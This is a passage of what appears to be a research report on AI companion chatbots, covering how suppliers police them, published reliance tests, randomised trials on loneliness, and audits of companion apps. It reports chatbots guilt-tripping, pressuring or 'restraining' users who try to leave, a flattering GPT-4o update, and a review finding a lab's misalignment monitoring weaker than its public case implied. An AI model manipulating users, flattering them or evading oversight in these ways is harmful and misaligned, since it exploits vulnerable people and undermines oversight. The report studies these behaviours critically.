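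A companion app may run on a model built by another company. Character.AI stopped developing its own models after its founders left and turned to free ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Many smaller apps instead send each message to a laboratory's servers through an API, a connection between two companies' software, and pay by the amount of text. Sacra notes that these apps avoid the expense of chips but depend on the supplier's prices and policies, which can change suddenly. An update to the supplier's model may also change how a user's longtime companion talks, even if the user has never heard of the supplier.

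Companies that rent a model from a frontier laboratory must follow the laboratory's rules. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy requires businesses to tell the public when they are talking to an AI and forbids using Claude for erotic chat. OpenAI opened a store for user-made versions of ChatGPT in January 2024 with a ban on any "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", but reporters found AI girlfriends there within days. Such rules can restrict content more easily than they can restrict a relationship. An app whose chatbot admits to being an AI, never mentions sex and talks to a lonely man for four hours every night would break neither of the Anthropic rules above, and a filter would not flag any single message.

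Enforcement also depends on how the app gets its model. A laboratory that rents out a model can scan the traffic, and OpenAI asks app developers to attach a scrambled identifier for each user so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole app. A company that downloads an open-weight model runs it on servers the laboratory cannot see. Meta attaches an acceptable-use policy to its Llama models but cannot check this traffic for violations, and DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence with almost no conditions. An app that switches from a rented model to an open-weight one to save money therefore also avoids its supplier's monitoring.

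### Testing before release

Companion companies test their products, but Chai's large trials measured engagement. On safety, companies mostly publish lists of features. In December 2024, two months after a mother sued Character.AI over her son's death, the company announced a separate model for teenagers, filters on what users and characters write, a notice after an hour's use and clearer reminders that characters are not real people. A parent can learn from such a list that a filter exists, but not how often it misses something or whether anyone stops using the product when the notice appears.

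A frontier laboratory normally publishes a system card with a major new model, reporting how it tested the model and what risks it found. The most demanding tests concern catastrophic risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI's own improvement. That version removed persuasion from the tracked risks and left it to other policies. A model could pass all of these tests and still be very unhealthy for people who use it as a companion.

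In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that held flattery in check. A small trial with users had gone well. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Meta's engineers found the same problem with thumbs-up ratings while training companion characters, so the hazard can appear in any product trained on such ratings.

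### How laboratories measure emotional reliance

OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests in October 2025. It uses the term for signs of an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. This is close to emotional dependence as this report uses the term. With advice from clinicians, the company also wrote guidance on how ChatGPT should respond. For example, if someone writes that they prefer talking to ChatGPT over people, the guidance calls for a kind reply that emphasizes the value of the people in their life.

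The test presents a model with more than 1,000 difficult conversations of this sort, and an automated grader checks each reply against the guidance. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 complied 50% of the time and the October version 97%. Later results have been less consistent. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported that the slower version, which reasons before it answers, scored 95.5% on its emotional-reliance test, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.1, released a month earlier. The quick version slipped from 94.5% to 93.8%. A newer model is therefore not automatically safer in this respect.

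OpenAI also estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The service had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people, a tenth of Character.AI's monthly audience a year later. OpenAI warned that such rare events are hard to count and that its estimates may change as its methods do. The clinicians it consulted agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable, so an automated grader's score of 97% is less precise than it appears.

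Anthropic has published more on how common such conversations are than on a pass rate. In June 2025 it reported that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional in purpose, such as counselling, coaching or companionship, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Its researchers and outside colleagues later examined 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might be weakening people's judgement. Their paper, released in January 2026, reported severe attachment to the chatbot in roughly one conversation in 1,200. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 0.15%, which is a share of people over a week. Anthropic counted conversations, so someone who is attached to Claude and talks to it every day would be counted many times.

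These tests grade what the chatbot writes or look for signs of attachment in what the user writes, but neither method shows whether the person sees friends less often three months later. A model may recommend calling a friend in every conversation and still lead the user to call friends less. Even so, publishing the scores lets outsiders question them, and a company that tests every new model can notice when one gets worse. Frontier laboratories have some need for these tests, since most people who turn to AI for company seem to use a general-purpose assistant rather than a companion product.

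### Who watches, and who keeps the words

Monitoring takes people as well as software. Disney hired 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees before the bankruptcy and left 18 to run the app, according to *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026). That is about one employee for every 670,000 monthly users. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company also relied on outside firms for cloud storage and safety services, and asked the court for permission to pay such vendors up to $2.5 million in overdue bills. An app can keep running this way, but its filters depend on vendors that a failing company may be unable to pay.

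OpenAI has far more staff than companion companies do, but with hundreds of millions of users it too must leave nearly all conversations to software. In September 2025 it introduced controls that can alert a parent if its systems detect that a teenager may be in acute distress. Of the three kinds of company, usually only a business that buys a model has a person ready to join the conversation. It may have a few thousand conversations a day about a narrow subject, and a trained employee can take over when a customer becomes upset.

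Data terms differ even more sharply, including between customers of the same company. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms state that it "may not train models on Customer Content", and OpenAI makes a similar promise to businesses. OpenAI normally keeps the text that apps send through its API for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Since the autumn of 2025, Anthropic has asked people who use Claude on their own accounts whether it may train on their chats. It keeps the chats for up to five years if they agree and about 30 days if they do not. A law firm, which has lawyers and a budget to bargain with, therefore gets stronger default protection for its questions about a contract than a widow gets for her late-night messages to the same model.

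Companion app companies usually claim broader rights to use conversations. Chai trained its reward model on its users' conversations, and Character.AI's privacy policy has allowed it to use chats to develop its AI. If an app rents its model from a laboratory, both companies' terms apply to the same message. The laboratory may have promised the app company not to train on it, but that promise does not bind the app company.

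### Differences of product, customer and money

Some of these contrasts come from what a company sells. Meta is one of the richest companies in the world, publishes detailed research and can afford any safety test, yet it still trained its characters to increase engagement. xAI develops frontier models and also sells animated companions. Wealth and technical skill evidently do not change what kind of product a companion is. A company that sells an ongoing relationship will want to know whether people come back, and will be tempted to train the companion to make them return.

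The data terms, by contrast, depend on who the customer is. Anthropic and OpenAI use the same engineers and servers for a hospital as for a teenager, but the hospital would refuse a contract that let them train models on its records. Companion companies could offer individuals the terms that businesses get. They would not need to be larger to do so, but they would lose training data, which Chai found valuable.

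Size and money matter most for testing, monitoring and survival. A company with 18 employees cannot collect 1,000 difficult conversations, pay clinicians to review the replies and repeat this for every new model. It could use larger companies' tests if they were published in full. Money also determines how long a company can sustain losses. Sacra's *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat* argues that Google, Meta and OpenAI can offer character chat at a loss because it keeps people using their other products. These companies therefore don't need to make money from each conversation, but holding people's attention becomes the feature's whole purpose.

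A laboratory's greater capacity for testing also doesn't guarantee that its tests are good enough. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined part of Anthropic's own risk assessment in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). In that section, Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But METR called the risk report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review covered catastrophic risk rather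 than harm to lonely users, for which there is even less evidence. METR could make its criticism only because Anthropic had written down its reasoning and shown outsiders more of it than it made public.

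## What controlled experiments have found

Universities, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) and the frontier laboratories OpenAI and Google DeepMind have run trials that measure loneliness, attachment and well-being. Their results seem to conflict at first. In one set of experiments, a chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as another person did. In another trial, a chatbot did no better than a one-sentence diary, and in a third, people became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI altogether.

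### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

The most informative trial is a four-week British study by Kirk and colleagues, which the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute ran in spring 2025. To test how relationship-seeking behaviour affects people, the researchers needed chatbots that differed in that behaviour and in as little else as possible. They used a steering vector rather than written instructions to be warm or formal, because a user can talk a chatbot out of such instructions.

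A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. If h stands for the activations at one layer and v for the vector, the steered model carries on from:

h′ = h + λv

The number λ sets how much of the vector the researchers add to the model. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = +1 they add one copy, and the model becomes warm, jokey and ready to claim feelings and experiences of its own. At λ = −1 they subtract one copy, and the model becomes cold and formal.

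To find v, the team had AI models write about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply (r₊) with a relationship-avoiding one (r₋). Training left the language model alone and adjusted only the vector, so as to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

−log σ( dβ [ log (π(r₊ | h + dv) / π(r₊ | h)) − log (π(r₋ | h + dv) / π(r₋ | h)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model gives to a reply, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the steered model may differ from the original. The value of d is +1 or −1 at random. When d is +1, the quantity shrinks if adding the vector makes the friendly reply more likely than before and the distant reply less likely. When d is −1, it shrinks if subtracting the vector does the opposite, so one vector works in both directions. The team trained 32 candidates and chose one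 for Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

Steering the model gave finer control than written instructions. Each unit of λ, the steering strength, moved an automated rating of relationship-seeking by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.83 points for equivalent instructions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. When simulated users demanded a change of style halfway through a conversation, the ratings of models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points, while the steered model's shifted by less than 0.25.

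The vector changed sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, as well as warmth. The model's average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. The trial stayed between −1 and +1, but participants who got a warmer chatbot probably also got a more flattering one, and the results cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

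Kirk and colleagues assigned about 400 people to each of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1). Half of all participants talked about their own lives and feelings, and the other half debated British policy. Half had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. The main comparison is between the two positive doses, which made the chatbot warm, and the two negative ones, which made it cold. It therefore doesn't show how using a warm chatbot compares with using none. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. Both studies recruited from the same pool, but people were not randomly assigned to one or the other, so comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence.

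On the first day, participants rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points a session while those of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so about half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold chatbots more engaging over time. They never found the warm ones noticeably more helpful. A company that judges a new model within hours, as Chai does, would see the 11-point advantage but not how much it shrinks over later sessions.

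Attachment did not fade in the same way. The trial measured separation distress by asking participants each Friday how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Their ratings averaged 6 points higher with warm chatbots. Participants also felt better understood by warm chatbots, by 10 points, and relied on and confided in them slightly more. At the end of the month, those with warm chatbots rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start. A single session had no detectable effect on these intentions a month later.

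These results partly fit the theory that wanting outlasts liking. Separation distress grew by about 1.9 points a week, even as the warm chatbots became less engaging. But it also grew with cold chatbots, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose a paid daily task as well as a chatbot. Warmth added 0.6 points of growth a week for each unit of λ, an effect that was barely statistically significant. Warm chatbots clearly cause more separation distress than cold ones, but the evidence that the difference keeps growing is weak. Feeling sad that something is ending is also different from craving it.

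The researchers also looked for attachment in participants' behavior. On the last day, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either finish immediately or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye. About 44% stayed, and the odds of staying were twice as high as after a single session. But many people also stayed to say goodbye to the coldest chatbot, and the warm and cold groups did not differ on average in how often they stayed. Some participants may have said goodbye out of politeness rather than attachment.

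Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their distress at separation from it rose or fell over the month, because averages can hide differences between individuals. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without becoming sadder to leave it. The remaining 23% liked it less but became sadder to leave it, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person fell into this last group. The increase was one in every 11 when people discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot rather than politics with a cold one. Even tiny changes in liking and distress can put someone in this group, so being in it is far less serious than having an emotional dependence that disrupts one's life.

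Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 rather than at the highest setting, and people liked the most effusive version less. In the team's test of 100 models, relationship-seeking scores rose by nearly a point a year from 2023 to 2025, which is roughly 0.4 units of λ a year. The median 2025 model scored about the same as the steered model at λ = 0.28, a little over halfway to the peak. If the trend has continued, the typical 2026 model is already at or past it.

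None of this showed up in participants' health scores. Before and after the month, they filled in standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary) in emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way, and by 0.04 in social health, with a margin of 0.06. In a trial this large, that is good evidence that a month of short chats with a warm chatbot leaves the average adult no better or worse off than a month with a cold one.

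The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who spent the month discussing their own problems finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who debated policy. Compared with the single-session group, those who discussed their problems had stayed level, while the debaters had improved a little. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the people who discussed their problems missed out on an improvement rather than being directly harmed, but this relies on comparing studies to which participants were not randomly assigned. The paper's margin of error for the debaters' improvement also does not match its estimate, so the size of that improvement is uncertain.

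Participants' beliefs changed more than their health. Those with warm chatbots rated them 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and became 5 points more willing to believe that AI systems are actually conscious.

### The ChatGPT trial and the trouble with heavy use

Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the other large trial of this kind. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to a text version, one with a neutral voice or one with an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. That made nine groups of about 109 people. The team measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

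The trial's abstract has changed since March 2025, when it reported that voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users. The current abstract reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any outcome. Anyone who still cites the trial for the benefits of voice is relying on the earlier abstract. Comparing nine groups on four outcomes involves many tests, and a few will look significant by chance unless the analysis corrects for that.

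In both versions, people who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, so this is not the finding of a randomised trial, as news reports often present it. Suppose two women are both assigned the text chatbot and personal topics, and one goes through a divorce in the second week. The divorce could lead her to talk to ChatGPT for an hour every night and also leave her lonelier than the other woman at the end of the month. To measure the effect of time spent, the researchers would have had to assign some people five minutes a day and others an hour.

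The link was also weak. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) report that these associations were no larger than about 0.06 on a standardised scale. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly across the whole trial, but they note that every group used a chatbot, so both might have fallen without one.

Shi and colleagues later examined a different question from the same trial, whether people would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among participants assigned personal conversations, preference for a human fell by 10.3% over the month and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The corresponding changes were 5.4% and 9.5% with open-ended conversations, and negligible with non-personal ones. Because the trial assigned topics at random, a real difference between these groups would be due to the conversations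 rather than to who chose to have them. This result is therefore stronger evidence than the correlation with heavy use, and it matches what the theory of path dependence predicts. But Shi and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference between groups and do not say whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points.

### Taking AI away

Researchers can also study chatbots' effects by having people stop using them. In summer 2026, Zhao and colleagues paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants. Some stopped for two weeks, while a comparison group stopped for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the team checked participants' ChatGPT histories for lapses on other devices.

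Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small change that would move a person of average loneliness from 50th to about 46th in a group of 100 ranked from least to most lonely. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and general well-being did not improve. They spent no less time working. Some had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of ChatGPT.

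Companionship can hardly explain this result, because about 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity and only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. By using AI, participants seem to have lost small everyday exchanges with other people. Those who used ChatGPT for more time each day did not benefit more from stopping, which hints that hours with a chatbot do not in themselves make people lonely. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more.

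This result calls for caution, partly because participants knew which group they were in, and people who have given up AI for a fortnight may expect to feel more sociable. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, which could distort the comparison if the lonelier people in one group were more likely to stay. Zhao and colleagues found similar effects after adjusting for dropout. But a difference of 0.10 with a p-value of 0.028 (the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect) needs repeating before anyone relies heavily on it.

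### Companions against people, word games and a diary

The best-known evidence of benefit comes from De Freitas and three colleagues, who published a series of experiments in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026. In one, a short conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long experiment, the companion continued to reduce loneliness from day to day. *CoMPASS* (2026), a paper on measuring one-sided attachment to chatbots, contrasts such a result with the many studies that link companion use to worse well-being.

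A two-week trial at the University of British Columbia compared texting a chatbot with texting a person. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities. Some chatted with Sam, a chatbot built to listen, sympathise and check in like a caring friend. Others texted a first-year student they did not know, and the rest wrote a one-sentence diary entry. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, and chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the diary did.

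Yet students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the diary, and Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Students expressed empathy in return more often when texting a person. The news release gives no effect sizes. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. Her explanation seems to conflict with the idea that companions keep people engaged by appealing to their urge to look after others, unless chatbots that act needy satisfy that urge better than Sam did. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, notes that students have plenty of chances to meet people, so companions might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

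Guingrich and Graziano, psychologists at Princeton University, assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. They used screenshots to check that participants did so. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Replika users reported a greater wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

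Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting. This suggests the word games were more habit-forming, which counts against the idea that companion apps hook anyone who tries them. But the result may not apply to people who download one because they want a companion. Word games are also a demanding comparison, because their makers publish a new puzzle every day. And the researchers had asked Replika users not to disclose anything sensitive, a reasonable protection that ruled out much of what makes a companion feel close.

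Participants who came to see Replika as more human, attributing feelings or awareness to it, also thought it had done more for their relationships. This finding is also a correlation, even though it comes from a trial. Scores on the social health questionnaire showed no matching change, so people who felt close to Replika may have judged its influence more generously.

Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, who encouraged 89 people to have emotional conversations with ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini while 60 others carried on as usual. The first group became more attached to their chatbot but not more dependent on it.

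### Flattery and memory

Other trials have varied one feature of a chatbot at a time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied flattery in a three-week trial of 1,364 Americans. Some participants had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with one of three versions of GPT-4o, which either affirmed whatever the user thought, stayed neutral or challenged the user. A comparison group used no assigned chatbot.

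People who used the flattering version of the chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-life social contact (5.51 on a seven-point scale) than people who used the neutral one (5.70), though they spent just as much time with others. They also became almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. Their lower satisfaction was statistically explained by how close the chatbot came to matching the people in their lives, possibly because it raised their standard for everyone else. Feeling understood by the chatbot did not on its own explain the difference.

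This is the closest thing so far to an experimental test of social reward hacking, since it shows that a reply style users like can make something else in their lives slightly worse. In a separate experiment with 500 people, 55% preferred the flattering version after trying all three, mainly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. But the fall in satisfaction was small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The comparison was with a neutral chatbot, and the group without an assigned chatbot answered only the first and last surveys. The dilemmas also involved questionable decisions, such as dropping a friend, where flattery can mislead most. As in the British trial, general well-being did not differ.

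Memory matters less than companion apps' prominent advertising of it suggests. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, a second was given the user's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third had neither. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, whichever version they used. Kirk and colleagues found that memory did not affect separation distress or health, though it made the chatbot seem somewhat more like a friend.

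Participants believed they were disclosing the same amount in every version, but when Akbulut and colleagues counted personal details in the messages, the number grew faster with the chatbot that remembered. After five days, users of that version and of the one that knew nothing about them felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, while users of the questionnaire version did not. The researchers suggest that a chatbot with a file of facts feels more like a machine and so competes less with people. The study had no group that used no AI, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from talking to a chatbot and how much from answering the same questions twice.

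### Why the results seem to disagree

| Trial | What people used | Compared with | Loneliness or social life |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | An AI companion | Another person, or videos | As much relief as from a person, soon after talking |
| UBC Psychology | A chatbot acting as a friend | A stranger, or a diary | No better than the diary after two weeks |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika | Word games | No difference after three weeks |
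| Kirk and colleagues | A warm chatbot | A cold one | No difference after four weeks |
| OpenAI and MIT | ChatGPT by voice or text | Each other | No significant difference after four weeks |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A flattering chatbot | A neutral one | Slightly less satisfaction with social contact over three weeks |
| Zhao and colleagues | No AI for two weeks | No AI for one day | Slightly less lonely without AI |

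Much of the difference between these results comes from what each trial compared the chatbot with. A chatbot can do better than a video, as well as a diary and worse than a stranger without the results contradicting each other. Trials that compare two chatbots cannot detect effects the two share. If warm and cold chatbots both made people a little lonelier, or both helped, to the same degree, Kirk and colleagues would still find no difference between them.

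The timing of the questions also matters. De Freitas and colleagues asked about loneliness around the time of the conversation, while the longer trials used questionnaires about how people generally feel. The students in British Columbia were in a better mood after each chat, but their loneliness had not changed two weeks later. In the British trial, warm chatbots also improved people's mood during conversations, but this effect shrank over the month.

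The trials also differ in how much of a person's day they change. Chatting with Replika took as little as ten minutes of the day, while a ban on AI affects every question a person would otherwise have asked it, including some they might have asked a colleague instead. That could be why Zhao and colleagues detected a change in loneliness and the trials that added a chatbot did not.

The other likely reason is sample size. A trial with 155 people in two groups has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is over four times the effect that Zhao and colleagues found. The Replika trial's finding of no significant difference therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit or harm. The British trial's narrow margins leave much less room for either.

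Results for therapy chatbots do not establish how companion products affect users either. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, notes that randomised trials are more common for chatbots that deliver a structured treatment, such as exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Unlike a companion, a course of exercises for depression has a goal and an end.

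### Heavy users, older people and minors

All these trials involved light use. A participant who attended every session of the British trial talked to the chatbot for at most three and a half hours over the month. Character.AI's average user reached that total in under two days, according to figures in the company's bankruptcy filing. None of these trials could have detected harm that begins at two hours a day or after a year, or that occurs mainly among people who have already fallen in love with a character. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year, but it was observational, and only 37% of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey.

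There is too little evidence to draw conclusions about isolated older people, who might have the most to gain. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three trials on loneliness with a total of 190 participants, and some of the trials may have used robots instead of chatbots. The pooled estimate suggests that the agents reduce loneliness, but its margin of error runs from a very large benefit to a large harm.

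Most experiments with children have not given them a companion to use. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) asked 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, to read two short conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose classmates had ignored her ideas. The first chatbot said that it cared and would always be there, while the second was kind but pointed out that AI has no feelings. The children rated the first chatbot as more human and more trustworthy, and they felt closer to it (3.62 versus 2.83 on a five-point scale). More children preferred the first chatbot than the second, but parents were more likely than their children to prefer the second.

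Children who preferred the first chatbot had poorer relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than the other children. Kim and colleagues did not assign those circumstances, so they may not explain the preference. Reading a script for a few minutes is also very different from talking to a character every night. But the experiment shows that changing a chatbot's wording, while keeping its advice much the same, can make a 12-year-old feel closer to it.

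A trial that took a companion away for a while would be easier to defend than one that gave children or lonely adults an intense companion for a year, which would be hard to justify. It would also reach people the existing trials miss. Researchers could recruit adults who already spend hours a day on a companion app, pay half of them to stop for a month, and compare the two groups' sleep, mood and contact with friends. They would have to watch closely for distress, since some participants would be giving up a companion they talk to more than they talk to any person.

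## What tests of live companion apps have found

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers built or adjusted the chatbot themselves. To learn how commercial products behave, researchers pose as users. They open accounts, send messages written by themselves or a language model, and sort the replies into categories, preferably with two people sorting independently. This method allows fair comparisons between apps and can reveal behaviour that a company would not advertise. But the testers choose the situations and invent the users, so the results don't show how often real users encounter the same behaviour or how it affects them.

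### Saying goodbye to six apps

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested what happens when a user tries to end a conversation. They chose five popular companion apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai) and, for contrast, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation.

In each test, GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot. The team then sent a goodbye picked at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and saved the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, using a new account or a fresh conversation each time. Two of the researchers sorted the replies and agreed on nearly all of them. No real users took part, although the abstract describes the goodbyes as "real farewells".

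The researchers judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, along with 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's, 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's. The widely quoted average of 37% (374 of 1,000 replies) excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the average to 31% of 1,200 replies. Both averages weight every app equally, regardless of how many people use it.

The manipulative replies used six tactics. About 34% suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer if left alone (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%) or hinted at something the user would miss (16%). In 13%, the chatbot wrote as though the user could not leave without its permission, and in 3% it carried on as if nobody had said goodbye. The shares add up to 107%, presumably because some replies combined tactics. Manipulation was defined broadly enough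 to include remarks a human friend might make, such as "You're leaving already?" Replies that restrained the user, for example by describing a character grabbing their arm, made up about 5% of all 1,000 replies.

De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether companies wrote these tactics into their chatbots' instructions or the models learned them in training. Training for engagement could produce them, but Chai, which has published the most about such training, had the lowest rate of the five. Some of the tactics may also have come from the characters tested. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the team picked popular characters at random, and some may have been jealous or possessive by design. Flourish's results show that a companion can let people leave without using these tactics, but it differs from the other apps in purpose and income as well as design, so we can't tell from the comparison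 which difference matters.

### What the tactics do to people

The same team ran three experiments on these replies, with samples that add up to 3,458 US adults, although the abstract gives 3,300. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the team built on GPT-4, and then sent a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the app test. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar goodbye from a fictional app and rated how likely they were to quit the app or criticise it to others.

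| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) | Intention to criticise (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| User is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| Chatbot will suffer | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Hint at something to miss | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |

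All five tactics kept people chatting longer. The paper's headline increase of "up to 14×" comes from the hint, in which Jessie mentioned wanting to say one more thing. People sent an average of 3.60 messages after it, compared with 0.23 after a neutral goodbye. The hint therefore added between three and four messages and less than a minute and a half of chatting. Some of the difference comes from ordinary manners because, unlike a farewell, an unfinished remark invites a reply.

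The team read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back. About 75% of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it, though others were less gentle. When Jessie claimed to exist only for the user, one person said they were leaving and that Jessie was "going to stop existing lol".

After the conversation ended, participants also rated how they had felt when the reply arrived, so these ratings depend on memory. Curiosity statistically explained part of the hint's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages under every tactic but none of the extra time, probably because annoyed people wrote back briefly to object. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of it.

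The remaining experiment, which randomly assigned 1,160 people to a hint or a neutral goodbye, provides stronger evidence on enjoyment. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 but left enjoyment at about 57, so people can evidently stay longer without enjoying themselves more. The hint worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. The guilt result is weaker evidence about long-term users because, as De Freitas and colleagues point out, guilt typically arises in relationships that are already close, and few people could have grown close to Jessie in 15 minutes.

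Restraint and claims of suffering raised participants' intention to quit by 24 to 28 points, so they could lose a company customers. The hint had no such effect, even though participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tracked only engagement and cancellations would therefore have reason to remove the arm-grabbing and keep the hint. However, participants were judging a fictional app from a single exchange, and real users may put up with more from a companion they like.

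### How often users might meet such replies

To estimate how often this happens, one can multiply the share of conversations that contain a goodbye by the share of goodbyes that get a manipulative reply. De Freitas and colleagues searched three other sets of conversations for 60 common parting phrases. They found them in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, 11.8% of those from an earlier experiment on loneliness and 23.2% of those on Cleverbot, a much older chatbot. With the five-app average of 37.4%, the lowest and highest estimates are:

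0.115 × 0.374 ≈ 4%

0.232 × 0.374 ≈ 9%

So roughly 4% to 9% of conversations might include a manipulative reply to a goodbye. This is only a rough guide, because none of the three sets of conversations came from the five apps behind the 37.4% figure. Flourish produced no manipulative replies, and conversations in the loneliness experiment had a 15-minute limit. The app test took place no later than May 2025, and companies may have changed their models since.

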